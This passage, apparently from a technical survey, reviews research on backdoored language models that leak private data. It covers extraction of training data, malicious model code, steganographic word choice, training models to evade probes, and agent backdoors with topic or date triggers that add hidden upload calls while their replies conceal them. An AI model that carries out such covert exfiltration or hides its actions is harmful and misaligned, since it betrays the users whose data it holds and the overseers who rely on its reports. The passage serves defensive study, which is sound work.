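The attack needs a great many answers from the model. Zhang and colleagues drew 2,000 for each opening word, or up to 100,000 for 50 words. The 94.9% result took 200 answers per training query, or about a million in total. A clinic that lets outsiders use its model could make the attack slow and conspicuous by limiting how many requests each account can send, but this wouldn't limit an attacker who has a copy of the weights.

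### Which changes stop the extraction

Zhang and colleagues trace the attack to a common setting in fine-tuning software. The software can calculate the loss on the whole query-response pair or on the response alone. Several popular tools, including the Hugging Face library used in the experiments, calculated it on the whole pair by default. The model then learns to predict the queries as well as the responses, and so memorises them.

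The remedy is to mask the query, so that the model still reads it during training but the loss ignores it. This worked in a test in the paper's appendix. The table below shows the result alongside other changes a customer might make. The scores measure how much of a generated query matches a real one, counting from the first word and taking the best of ten attempts. The differential privacy rows come from a separate experiment on mathematics problems. In those rows, ε is the privacy budget, explained in the last part of this section.

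| Change by the customer | Model | Match without the change | Match with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking the queries | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.5% | 14.3% |
| Using LoRA | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.5% | 63.1% |
| Using LoRA | Llama 3.1-8B | 81.5% | 72.0% |
| Quantising to 8 bits | Llama 3.1-8B | 81.5% | 81.3% |
| Adding safety training | Llama 3.1-8B | 81.5% | 79.7% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 4 | Llama 3.1-8B | 83.0% | 3.0% |
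| Differential privacy, ε = 100 | Llama 3.1-8B | 83.0% | 4.2% |

The score with masking, 14.3%, is lower than the 27.4% that an honest model scored without it, so masking seems to remove most of the attack's effect. Zhang and colleagues present this test as evidence for why the attack works and do not list masking among the defences. Their conclusion that no defence was satisfactory is therefore too pessimistic for customers who can train on responses alone. However, they tested masking on only one model and one dataset, and did not measure whether it makes the model less useful.

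Masking also leaves the responses unprotected. The clinic's finished letters contain names and diagnoses too, and the model has to train on them to learn the clinic's style. This attack does not target responses, but another might, so the clinic would still need to remove from the letters any details the model does not have to learn.

The recovered data matched the training data more closely with each pass of fine-tuning, levelling off after seven or eight passes. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken some other backdoors, but this one leaks the data the model learns during fine-tuning.

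A customer could look for the backdoor by asking the model, in their own words, to repeat its training queries, but this test gave mixed results. When the supplier's secret instruction was a normal sentence, a differently worded request still recovered 26.7% of the queries, compared with 4.6% from a model without the backdoor, and a careful customer might notice the difference. When the instruction had no natural meaning, the same request recovered only 6.2%, so a low recovery rate is weak evidence that the model is safe.

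### Stealing keys through the model's code

Some private data is hard to extract this way. A password or an access key looks like random characters and may appear only once in thousands of records, so the model is unlikely to memorise it. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) targets such strings by tampering with the code that comes with a model, without changing its weights.

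Many models include their own program files, which define the network's calculations. The customer's software runs these files when it loads the model. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face required running such files. An attacker can put malicious code in them that runs throughout fine-tuning and looks for patterns typical of keys, phone numbers and identity numbers. When the code finds a matching string, it secretly adds a training example that links the string to a numbered request, and repeats that example until the model has memorised it.

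After the customer deploys the model, the attacker sends the numbered requests one after another. Each answer includes a check code calculated from the stolen string, so the attacker can tell whether the model memorized the string or made it up. Unlike ordinary malware, the attacker's code doesn't have to send the stolen data out over the internet itself, so the theft works even if the clinic fine-tunes its model on a computer with no network connection.

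Code can search the customer's training data, create new examples and decide how often the model sees them, whereas altered weights can only influence what the model learns from the customer's training. In tests on email, medical and programming data, the code-based attack recovered at least 98% of the planted secrets exactly, while Zhang and colleagues' method recovered none. The researchers used artificial secrets because public datasets have usually had the real ones removed. Real training data is often less clean. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 inspection in which South Korea's privacy regulator found national identity and credit-card numbers in the training data of six AI providers.

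The attack's exact recovery rate on a 3-billion-parameter model fell to 67% when secrets made up 0.68% of the text instead of 0.37%, but it was still 85% on an 8-billion-parameter model. Limiting requests is less effective against this attack than against Zhang and colleagues' because the attacker needs only about one request per secret. In one experiment, fewer than 900 requests would collect about 850 secrets.

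The malicious files are human-readable code, but they got past every check the researchers tried. Four security scanners raised no alerts. Two AI models reviewed the code 30 times in total and never identified it as a backdoor or a way to steal training data. In the example the paper reproduces, the model called the handling of gradients unusual and risky but attributed it to poor engineering. The researchers asked the models for a routine safety review and gave no hint that a backdoor might be present, so a review that looked for one might do better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a person could find the attack by tracing how data moves through the code.

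More simply, the clinic can avoid running the supplier's code by choosing a model whose design the standard software already supports and turning off the setting that permits custom code. It can also remove passwords and identity numbers from the letters before fine-tuning. No attack can recover them if they were never in the training data, and the model does not need them to learn how the clinic writes.

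### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, whatever method the attacker uses, whereas the defences so far each deal with a particular attack. If two datasets differ in a single record, the probability of any given training result with one dataset is at most e^ε times its probability with the other, plus a very small allowance δ. A smaller ε, known as the privacy budget, gives stronger protection.

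The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is DP-SGD. At each training step, the software limits the size of each record's gradient so that no single record can change the weights much. It then adds random noise to the combined gradient to hide each record's remaining influence.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain patient's letter was in the clinic's data. Ignoring δ, the best possible attack can raise that to about 2.7% with a budget of ε = 1, and to about 97% with a budget of ε = 8. A budget of 8 therefore allows an almost complete loss of privacy for that patient.

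People have used budgets this loose because real attacks usually achieve much less than the theory allows. In the worst case, one weight receives a large gradient if a certain record is present and none if it is absent, which rarely happens in an honest model. Feng and Tramèr showed that a malicious supplier can make it happen. They prepared image models in which one unit responded only to a chosen record. They could then tell whether that record was in the training data almost as well as the theory permits, just by querying the finished model. The mathematical guarantee still held, but without the extra safety people had relied on. Feng and Tramèr conclude that budgets above about 8 are unsafe when the customer does not trust the supplier.

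Their result seems to conflict with the last row of the earlier table, where a budget of 100 almost stopped the extraction. But Zhang and colleagues' attack requires the model to memorise whole sentences, which even a little noise disrupts, whereas Feng and Tramèr's attack only has to answer one yes-or-no question about a record it was built to detect. A loose budget can therefore defeat the extraction attack as published, but it is not guaranteed to protect against an attacker who designs a model with the noise in mind.

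A tight privacy budget is safer but can ruin the model. In the mathematics experiment, the model fine-tuned without differential privacy solved 14.0% of the test problems. With ε = 4 it solved 1.2%, and even with ε = 100 it solved only 4.6%. Training with differential privacy also took about one and a half times as much time and memory. The dataset had 5,000 examples, about as many as the clinic has letters, and noise tends to do more damage when there are few records. Writing letters is a different task, so the clinic would have to measure its own loss of quality.

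Even a very tight privacy budget protects individual records, but not necessarily everything in them. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on emails with ε = 0.05, which means a single record can change the probability of any result by only about 5%. They could not extract any of the target email addresses when they started from a model they had not tampered with, but they extracted three when they started from their prepared model and used a published copy of the emails with the private details removed. This may be because the same addresses appeared in several emails, since the guarantee weakens each time a piece of information is repeated. A clinic that writes to the same patient many times would have the same problem.

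In the one test that Li and colleagues report, differential privacy with ε = 4 also stopped the theft of keys, reducing exact recovery to zero. It again removed much of the benefit of fine-tuning, including more than half of the improvement on tasks that required the model to learn a new ability. Li and colleagues add that malicious code could detect the privacy protection and switch it off during training, but they report no experiment in which it did so. The claim is plausible because the supplier's code and the privacy software run in the same program. The clinic would then wrongly believe that its model was private, so it can rely on differential privacy only if it also refuses to run the supplier's code.

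## Leaks hidden in the text the model writes

A supplier who cannot get the clinic's old letters may still want the data in the model's current context, such as a patient's record or a note from the memory store. The model's writing can leak that data because the clinic sends much of what the model writes to outsiders. A backdoored model can copy private text openly into its answer, or hide the data in the wording of a letter that looks normal.

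### Copying the context openly

Wen and colleagues, who built the backdoor triggered by text length, used it to make a model print its system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer writes and users normally do not see. In the poisoned training examples, the answer to any long enough question was the system prompt. They used only ten different system prompts and left the rest of the training data, a set of programming tasks, unchanged.

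They then gave the model system prompts it had never seen, and counted a leak only if the answer contained the prompt's exact text. With the trigger set at 64 tokens, the model leaked the prompt in 15% of trials at 60 tokens and in every trial at 67. The backdoor switches on gradually because a model represents neighbouring positions in similar ways. The model also copied system prompts made of random characters with high accuracy, which shows that it had learned to copy whatever was in that part of its context rather than recite the ten prompts from its training.

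A second experiment tested what the backdoor responds to, using a version that makes the model misclassify news articles of 90 tokens or more. The researchers took articles of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers that the software feeds to the model. Adding the same amount to every position had no effect. Tripling the gaps between positions set off the backdoor every time, although the words were the same. The attack therefore still worked 90.5% of the time against a defence that deletes unusual words from the input. The small drop came from texts that the deletions had made too short. Wen and colleagues suggest asking a model similar questions at different lengths and watching for sudden changes in its behaviour.

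Retraining the model reduced the leak but did not remove it. After the researchers fine-tuned the compromised programming model to classify news articles, an unrelated task, it still revealed its system prompt about 40% of the time when triggered. It classified 91.55% of the articles correctly, against 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so a user could not have detected the backdoor from its accuracy on the new task.

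The clinic's standing instructions may contain nothing worth stealing, unless they include a password. An open leak is also easy to notice, because a doctor who found the instructions in a draft letter would report it, and a filter that compares answers with the private text would catch an exact copy. The attack is more useful to an outsider who can talk to the model directly.

### Disguising the copy

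*RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the documents that a deployer's software retrieves. When the backdoor is triggered, the model writes out the documents in an altered form that the attacker can turn back into the original text. The paper uses three models of about 3 billion parameters to compare this backdoor with others that copy documents word for word or paraphrase them.

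The disguised leak succeeded in 58% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model and the data. On average, its success rate was within 3 percentage points of the rate for word-for-word copying and 38 points higher than the rate for paraphrasing, which loses details. Three defences designed to detect leaks, including one that compares answers with the retrieved documents, reduced the disguised leak's success rate by at most 10 points, but reduced the rate for word-for-word copying by up to 100 points.

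Success here means substantial overlap between the recovered text and the original, not an exact match. This makes the results for program code hard to interpret, because models without a backdoor met that standard 40% to 44% of the time simply by writing code similar to what they had retrieved. For medical conversations and company emails, the rate without a backdoor was 1% or less, so those results are better evidence of a leak.

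Chen and colleagues report that the backdoor also survived further fine-tuning on clean data. But the disguised text does not read like normal language, so a person who saw it would know something was wrong. The attacker also has to send the trigger to the model and read the answer, which is impossible if only the clinic's doctors can use the model.

### One bit per word

Unlike RAGLeak, TrojanStego needs no trigger and produces ordinary-looking text. Meier and colleagues based it on steganography, which hides a message inside something that looks harmless.

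A computer stores text as bits, each either 0 or 1. The attacker divides the model's vocabulary into two groups, one for each value, and trains the model to pick each token from the group that matches the next bit of the secret. For example, if the next bit is 1 but the most natural word, "pleased", is in group 0, the model writes "glad" from group 1 instead, and the sentence still makes sense. The attacker can then recover the bits by looking up each token's group, without seeing the prompt or running the model.

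With two groups, each token carries one bit. With k groups, each token would carry log₂ k bits, but the model would have fewer suitable words to choose from at each step. ASCII, a standard way of storing text, uses 8 bits per character, so a four-character secret takes 32 tokens, or a sentence or two. A 16-digit card number takes 128 tokens in ASCII. There are only 10¹⁶ such numbers, and log₂ 10¹⁶ is about 53.2, so 54 tokens would be enough to encode the whole number as a single binary number. The model would then have to do that conversion as it writes, which is harder than encoding one character at a time. Meier and colleagues used plain ASCII.

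An item from a list the attacker prepared in advance takes even less space. Ten bits can identify one of 1,000 diagnoses. But a patient record of 4,000 characters comes to 32,000 bits, which would fill more than a hundred letters of 300 tokens each. The channel is therefore suited to passwords, identity numbers and single facts.

### Why the model needs no network access

The attack works even if the model runs on a computer with no internet connection, because the hidden data leaves in letters that the clinic sends anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this channel matters even when a deployer inspects every tool call, though hidden text carries much less data than a web request.

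The attacker still has to read the text, and the context has to contain something that the attacker does not already know. A letter to a patient usually draws only on that patient's record, so an attacker who posed as a new patient would learn little from the hidden bits. The risk is greater if the context also contains a password or a note about somebody else from the memory store. Published documents are a better target. If the clinic used the model to draft an annual report from hundreds of records, all those records would have been in the model's context, and anyone could read the report.

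### How reliably the secret gets through

Meier and colleagues trained their models on 100 everyday prompts, each combined with many different four-letter secrets. The labeled secret came before the question, and the system prompt told the model never to mention the secret. The table gives the share of answers from which the researchers recovered all 32 bits of a secret that the model had not seen in training.

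| Model | Fine-tuning method | Prompts seen in training | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Full | 87.4% | 56.1% |
| Llama 8B | LoRA | 89.9% | 26.7% |
| Ministral 8B | Full | 78.0% | 59.7% |
| Ministral 8B | LoRA | 65.9% | 15.2% |

According to the published paper's results, accuracy was 87% on prompts the model had trained on, where only the secrets were new, and 56.1% on new prompts. The abstract wrongly describes the 87% as accuracy on "held-out prompts", meaning prompts kept out of training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* repeats the mistake.

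How well the supplier can predict the customer's prompts determines which column is closer to a real attack. The supplier of a medical letter-writing model knows roughly what its customers will ask for, but not the exact wording or the layout of their records.

The fully fine-tuned Llama model got 97.1% of individual bits right on new prompts, but only 56.1% of secrets came through intact, because a few wrong bits are enough to spoil a secret. An attacker who receives several texts hiding the same secret can correct errors by taking the most common value for each bit. With three texts, exact recovery on familiar prompts rose from 78.0% to 97% for the fully fine-tuned Ministral model. A clinic that writes to the same hospital several times about one patient could unknowingly supply such texts.

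The models were much less accurate on longer secrets, getting between 80.4% and 88.5% of the bits right for secrets of 40 to 64 bits. Even at the higher rate, if errors were independent, all 54 bits of a card number would be correct less than once in 500 attempts. Meier and colleagues expect that training on secrets of different lengths would help, since their models were trained only on 32-bit secrets.

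Accuracy also fell when the secret was in the middle of a long passage, from 96% of bits correct to 71%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers call 71% high for a situation not covered in training, but at that rate the model would almost never transmit a whole secret correctly in one attempt. The clinic's model would usually operate under these harder conditions, because a medical record is long and nothing in it is labeled "secret". The supplier would also have to train the model to choose which detail to hide.

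### What readers and benchmarks can notice

People in the study detected the compromised models quite well, although the abstract also says that the models "can evade human detection". Three annotators judged each text by majority vote. When they saw a normal answer and a compromised one side by side, they picked out the compromised one 86% of the time for Ministral and 91% for Llama. When they judged single answers, half of which were compromised, they were right 80% and 79% of the time, respectively. They noticed signs such as odd spellings and capital letters, which appeared when the natural token was in the wrong group.

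These annotators knew that some texts were compromised, but a busy doctor has no reason to suspect it. A single suspicious letter is also weak evidence. If the annotators' mistakes were split evenly between compromised and uncompromised texts, they would flag about one in five letters from an uncompromised model. Judging the model by a batch of letters works better, because out of 20, such readers would flag about 16 from a compromised model and about 4 from an uncompromised one.

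Hiding data also made the models worse at some tasks. The fully fine-tuned Llama model lost 11.3% on two general benchmarks and stayed level on two others. The largest losses were on a test of following precise instructions, such as writing in a required format. Llama's score fell by up to 19.4% and Ministral's by up to 55.3%, probably because having to pick from half the vocabulary makes it harder to meet strict requirements. Meier and colleagues point out that a supplier could avoid suspicion by advertising the model for a specialised task that few people test carefully.

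### Retraining and editing

Further fine-tuning removed the hidden behaviour almost completely. After about 1,500 clean examples, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 65%, and the researchers could not recover any complete secret. After 7,000 examples, it was 50%, the same as guessing. The clinic has a few thousand letters, which is between these two numbers of examples, so its own fine-tuning would probably stop this version of the attack.

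The length-triggered leak held up better, perhaps because the two tests used different kinds of retraining. Meier and colleagues retrained their models on clean answers to the same sort of general requests they had used for the attack, which directly corrects the word choices that carry the secret. Wen and colleagues retrained theirs on an unrelated task, which was unlikely to change how the model answered programming questions. Hiding a secret is also harder than copying text. It requires the right choice at every token, so small changes to the weights can ruin it, while language models already copy text well.

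Editing the output can damage the message too. If somebody replaces a token, the new one falls into the wrong group half the time. A doctor who replaced four of the 32 tokens would leave the secret intact only one time in 16. Inserting or deleting a token is worse because it shifts every later bit.

Light editing is not a reliable defence, though, because the models repeated the secret throughout the text. The Llama model with an adapter got 97.6% of bits right in the second stretch of 32 tokens and 95.8% in the third. The attacker needs only one unchanged stretch, and a doctor who corrects a single sentence may leave several. Rewriting the whole letter would damage every copy of the secret, and a filter could do this automatically.

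Hidden messages in a future attack might survive more editing. *STEAD* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses error-correcting codes to make hidden messages that survive tampering. However, its sender runs the model and hides the message on purpose, and the method relies on a type of language model that produces parts of a text in parallel. A supplier would have to train similar behaviour into a model that somebody else runs.

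### Harder to decode, but visible inside the model

TrojanStego's original encoding is easy to break. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) showed that simple classifiers could learn, with perfect accuracy, both how it divides the vocabulary and how it encodes the secret. A defender who suspected the scheme could therefore read the stolen data and prove the leak. The paper also presents a version that divides the vocabulary using a secret key, which makes the message much harder to read without the key.

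The new division also follows patterns the model has already learned about words, which makes it easier to learn. Exact recovery rose from 17% to 30% for a Llama adapter and from 24% to 43% for a Ministral adapter, both on 8-billion-parameter models. The attack still depended heavily on the style of the prompts. With models trained on general instructions, it recovered at most 5% of secrets when the prompts asked for summaries of encyclopedia articles. Adapters trained only to hide secrets lost about 9 to 19 points on benchmarks, but those also trained on ordinary examples lost about 3 to 7.

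Westphal and colleagues argue that defenders cannot detect hidden messages by comparing the model's word probabilities with those of its base model, because benign fine-tuning also changes the probabilities, often by as much. In their experiments, the changes in most of the compromised models fell within the range that heavy fine-tuning normally produces.

The researchers looked inside the model instead. A model that encodes a secret in its text has to carry the secret through to its final layers, where the words are determined, while an uncompromised model has little use for it there. The researchers trained probes, small statistical models that predict the secret from the network's internal activity. In most of the compromised models, probes on the final layer predicted 95% to 100% of the bits, compared with about 60% in the base models. Those probes required knowledge of how the attacker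 had divided the vocabulary. A second kind, which tries to recover the secret itself, didn't require that knowledge, but its results were less clear for one fully fine-tuned model.

*Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas et al., 2026) tested this detection on five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The secrets could be any four printable characters, which gives about 81 million possibilities. With new prompts and new secrets, the researchers recovered between 37.5% and 61.5% of the secrets exactly. The models' average benchmark scores fell by 0.8 to 6.4 points. A simple probe and a more flexible one each missed one model, but together they detected all five.

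The researchers then trained the same models to evade the probes. Neither probe detected any of them, and exact recovery rose to between 58% and 79%. But both probes detected all five models when every test prompt used the same sentence pattern and only the topic varied. The paper's explanation is that the evasive models mix the secret with information about each prompt's wording, so a probe cannot separate the two. If the wording hardly varies, the models have little to mix the secret with.

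The clinic could run such a test because it has the weights, but it would also need a specialist and the base model for comparison. It would have to guess what kind of secret the supplier is after, since the test involves planting known secrets in the prompts. The evasive models had not been trained against the restricted prompts, so a supplier who expected the test might evade it better. The researchers set their 5% false-positive rate using unmodified base models and did not measure the rate for honestly fine-tuned models, which may be higher.

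### Leaks without any backdoor

An honest model can mistakenly disclose private data to someone who shouldn't have it. It can also leak a secret without mentioning it, because everything in the context slightly changes the probability of every word the model writes. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) used these changes to recover a four-digit PIN from lists of random numbers.

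They put the PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B with an instruction not to reveal it, then asked the model for ten random even numbers. The attacker in this experiment has a copy of the same model and knows the rest of the prompt. For each possible PIN s, the attacker calculates how likely the model would have been to write the observed lists:

score(s) = Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) · log P(yᵢ | s)

Here yᵢ is the i-th list, Tᵢ is its length in tokens, and P(yᵢ | s) is the probability that the model writes this list when the PIN is s. The PIN with the highest score is the best guess. One list gives little evidence, but the evidence accumulates over many lists. If each list were 1.5 times as likely under the true PIN as under a wrong one, 20 lists together would be about 3,300 times as likely.

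With about 20 lists for each PIN, the attack identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, out of 10,000 possibilities, and the correct PIN was among its top five guesses for 36 of them. The researchers had already removed every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it by one digit, so an ordinary filter would have found nothing. In an easier test, the attacker had to work out from a single list which of four PINs, if any, was in the prompt. Warning the model in the prompt about an audit for leaks cut accuracy from 79.2% to 44.0%, which is still above the 20% expected from guessing.

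The attack has worked only in narrow conditions so far. It failed when the model had to choose numbers from 1 to 10, because the lists came out almost the same whatever the PIN was. In small tests on two other models, it recovered one of six PINs from one model and none of six from the other. It also worked less well when the attacker used a different model to calculate the probabilities. A supplier has the weights it published, but the clinic's fine-tuning changes them, which would probably make the supplier's copy less useful. The supplier would also have to know most of the prompt, including the patient's details. Bhardwaj and colleagues have not yet extended the attack to ordinary prose such as letters.

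They recommend keeping passwords and sensitive records out of the model's context whenever it writes text for outsiders. The clinic can do this for its passwords but not for every medical detail.

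## Leaks through an agent's tool calls

An agent can leak private data on its own. It can look up data that nobody showed it, send that data to an outside address, and then write the reply that the user expected. A model that can only write text leaks data only if someone puts the data into its context and someone sends its output to the outside world.

### What tools add to the risk

After each tool call, the software adds the result to the context and the model continues, so a single request can involve several calls. Suppose a doctor asks the clinic's model for a referral letter to a memory specialist. The model looks up the patient's record, checks the memory store for notes from earlier sessions, searches the web for the specialist's address and writes the letter, which is usually all the doctor sees.

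An attacker who uses these tools can get a whole patient record through a single file upload. The attacker doesn't need to obtain one of the clinic's letters, and the model doesn't need to encode the data in its wording.

Many agent frameworks let the model make several tool calls in one step and run them together, so a malicious call can run alongside the one the user's request needs. The model writes its reply separately afterwards, and nothing guarantees that the reply describes everything the model did.

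Data can also leak by routes other than web requests. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes a model that hides data in DNS lookups, which computers use to find a website's numerical address. It also mentions an open-source demonstration in which an adapter sends the data by email.

Experiments on hidden conditional behaviour in language models go back to *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to produce harmful text only in response to a cue such as a particular year. Later researchers applied the idea to agents, but their experiments share some limits. The models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters, which is typical of what an organisation might run on its own machines but far smaller than the leading hosted models. The researchers tested them in simulated environments with invented users and data, and trained the models in each study to leak data in only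 one or two ways.

### An ordinary topic as the trigger

In Back-Reveal, the attack by Zhang and Pei, the trigger is a combination of one to five ordinary words from the victim's field, in any order and anywhere in the request. Zhang and Pei chose words that are common in the field and rare elsewhere, so the intended victims type them during normal work. One version targets people who care for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, and one of its triggers is the name of a drug for it.

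If the clinic's model contained this backdoor, a leak would go through four stages:

1. A doctor asks what to watch for when a patient starts taking the drug.
2. The model calls the memory tool and receives whatever the store holds, such as names, locations, contact details and summaries of earlier conversations.
3. The model makes two tool calls in one step. One is a normal web search about side effects. The other requests a page from the attacker's server, whose address resembles that of a reference site, and the stored data travels at the end of the address, where search terms usually go.
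4. The server returns accurate information about the drug, and the model answers the doctor's question.

The second stage looks harmless because a helpful assistant often checks its earlier notes. The third differs from normal behaviour only by one extra tool call. The model encodes the stolen data in a standard format for web addresses, which makes it look like a meaningless string. The string is not encrypted, so an investigator with complete logs could decode it and read exactly what the model sent. However, many agent programs display only a shortened address or a summary of the call, and either would hide the encoded data.

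Zhang and Pei trained three open-weight models for each of three groups: the carers, people who stream live video, and students of AI. They sent each model 1,000 requests containing a trigger. They counted an activation if the model called the memory tool and then wrote a request to the attacker's address. The ranges in the table cover the three groups.

| Model | Activation, one-word trigger | Activation, five-word trigger | False activation, one word | False activation, five words | Chat benchmark, before and after |
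|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3–94.7% | 97.9–98.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 7.89, 7.82 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 95.2–95.5% | 98.3–98.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 8.05, 7.98 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.2–96.6% | 98.7–98.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 8.21, 8.14 |

Activation was above 94% in every case. Longer triggers worked slightly better but come up less often in real work. If 100 of the clinic's requests in a month mention the drug, and only 10 of those contain two more trigger words, a one-word trigger would produce about 95 leaks and a three-word trigger about 10.

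The longer trigger is still attractive to an attacker because it causes fewer false activations, in which the model contacts the attacker's server without the trigger and leaves an unexplained connection in the victim's logs. The false activation rate was at most 0.3% for triggers of two or more words. Over 1,000 unrelated requests, a rate of 1.2% means about 12 such connections, and 0.1% means one. Zhang and Pei measured these rates on 5,000 general-purpose requests. The clinic's unrelated requests would still be about medicine, so its rate could be higher.

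The backdoor lowered scores on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversation quality, by less than 1%, little more than the variation between repeated runs. A customer who compared chat scores would have no reason to reject the model. MT-Bench also doesn't test tool use, so it would not show an extra tool call.

Zhang and Pei used 2,500 poisoned examples for each trigger and 50 triggers for each group of users, or 125,000 examples per group. Nobody could slip that many into an honest supplier's dataset unnoticed, so the attack in this form needs a malicious supplier.

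### Repeated leaks in one conversation

The attacker's server can keep the attack going through the text it returns. That text contains other words from the same topic, and the model repeats some of them in its answer. These words stay in the context, so the backdoor can activate again on the user's next message even if that message contains no trigger. The returned text also mentions subjects that lead the model to ask follow-up questions. In one of the paper's examples, a carer's answers reveal the family's location, the mother's insurance and the carer's working hours.

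Zhang and Pei illustrate this with invented conversations. They calculated how much data leaks over a whole conversation instead of measuring it. They multiplied the single-turn activation rate by the rate at which the server's text reached the model, and assumed that each successful turn reveals up to two new details. They also assumed that users keep talking and answer the questions, and they call the result an upper bound. Their formula for less cooperative users gives lower totals than the ones they report. Neither the formula nor the totals are a sound basis for estimating what a real conversation would leak.

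The measured single-turn result does not depend on any of this. The agent sends the stored data in its request, before the server's text arrives, so a filter on incoming text cannot stop the first leak.

### A date as the trigger

A topic trigger works only if the user raises the topic. SilentCall, the attack by Pallakonda and colleagues, instead uses the year in the system date as its trigger, which agent software often includes in the model's instructions. The model behaves normally until the year is 2026. It then makes the tool call the user needs and adds another that uploads the machine's environment settings, where software often keeps passwords and keys. A customer who tested the model in December 2025 would have seen nothing wrong, and every copy in use would have started leaking on 1 January.

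Pallakonda and colleagues built their training data from about 9,500 conversations, written by language models, in which an assistant does software work by running commands. They made two otherwise identical copies of each conversation: a clean one dated before 2026, and a poisoned one dated in 2026 that also contained the upload and its result. They trained adapters for two models on 3,181 of these pairs and kept the other conversations for testing. They also trained a comparison version of each model on the clean copies alone.

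| Model | Version | Correct tool call, earlier years | Upload, 2026 | Upload, earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before fine-tuning | 57.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Clean copies only | 87.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Clean and poisoned copies | 88.0% | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Before fine-tuning | 60.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Clean copies only | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Clean and poisoned copies | 89.3% | 99.7% | 0.6% |

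The clean versions never uploaded anything, so the poisoning must have caused the uploads. The poisoned versions were also as good as the clean ones at their intended work, and about 30 percentage points better than the models before fine-tuning. A customer who compared them with the original models would have had good reason to choose the poisoned ones.

The customer would not have detected the poisoning from general benchmarks either. Across 18 benchmarks, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models averaged within 0.6 points of the original. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged about 6 points below their original, but the clean fine-tuned version fell even further, so the loss came from fine-tuning in general.

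In 95% to 97% of cases, the model made the upload in the same step as the tool call the user needed. In the remaining 3% to 5%, the upload was the only tool call in that step, so a person reading the list of tool calls would notice it more easily.

A trigger that is always present also makes the attack easy to notice for anyone watching the network. An agent that handled 300 requests a day would attempt about 299 uploads to the same place on its first day. The attacker may need only one, since a stolen password can work until somebody changes it. Zhang and Pei's topic trigger would cause fewer upload attempts and draw less attention.

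The upload requires an agent that can run commands. Pallakonda and colleagues tested one upload command, one trigger and one family of models. They point out that nothing in the training depends on the date, so any condition the model can read from its context, such as a region, an account or a topic, could replace it. That is plausible given the other attacks in this section, but they did not test it.

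### Why the replies never mention the upload

None of the poisoned models mentioned the upload in a reply under greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next token. With more random sampling, the average rate of mentions stayed below 0.4%.

Models normally mention such uploads, but the poisoned models had learned to leave them out. When Pallakonda and colleagues gave the original model a context that contained the same upload and its result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies.

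This happens because of how the researchers built the training data. They inserted the upload into finished conversations and left the assistant's later replies unchanged, so those replies describe only the legitimate work. A model trained to imitate these poisoned copies learns to make the upload and then reply as it would have without it. The attacker does not have to reward concealment or include examples of lying.

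The researchers also tried a second stage of training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. On poisoned examples, one reward term gave full credit if the model did not mention the upload and half credit if it did. But the models were already not mentioning the upload after the first stage, so the reward could not improve on this. The second stage did not make the upload noticeably more reliable either.

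The count of mentions would miss a vague remark such as "I also backed up your settings," because Pallakonda and colleagues searched the replies for a distinctive string from the upload command. Such remarks were probably rare, since the models had trained on replies that did not refer to the upload at all.

The result means that an agent's own summary is poor evidence of what it did. Users who approve tool calls automatically and read only the summary would see an accurate account of the work they asked for, but no mention of the upload. The record of tool calls is better evidence, because the model has to write the upload there for the software to run it. Pallakonda and colleagues could detect the backdoor both from those calls and by testing the published weights.

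### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

An attacker who controls only part of the training data needs to know how much of it to poison. Pallakonda and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They considered the backdoor installed if the model made the upload in at least 90% of triggered requests.

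No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half the data. Installation became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. The poisoned share of the data predicted installation poorly. The backdoor was installed in 22 of 48 runs where the share was 25% to 35%, but in only 6 of 17 runs where it was 35% to 45%. A supplier therefore cannot rely on diluting poisoned examples with more clean ones.

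Near the threshold, the outcome depended partly on chance. Four runs used the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples and differed only in the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples. The resulting models made the upload in 23.1%, 88.6%, 99.6% and 99.7% of triggered requests. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a supplier could not have used the loss to tell which models had a working backdoor.

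Clean examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 made the upload in at most 2% of requests without the trigger. Only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones were that selective. With 795 clean examples, the typical compromised model made the upload in 94% of requests without the trigger. The model learns from clean examples when to leave the upload out, and with too few of them it learns to make the upload whatever the year.

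This makes it harder to poison a dataset. An attacker who contributes to somebody else's dataset needs enough poisoned examples for the backdoor to work, and at least as many clean ones in the dataset. An honest supplier's dataset will usually already have enough clean examples.

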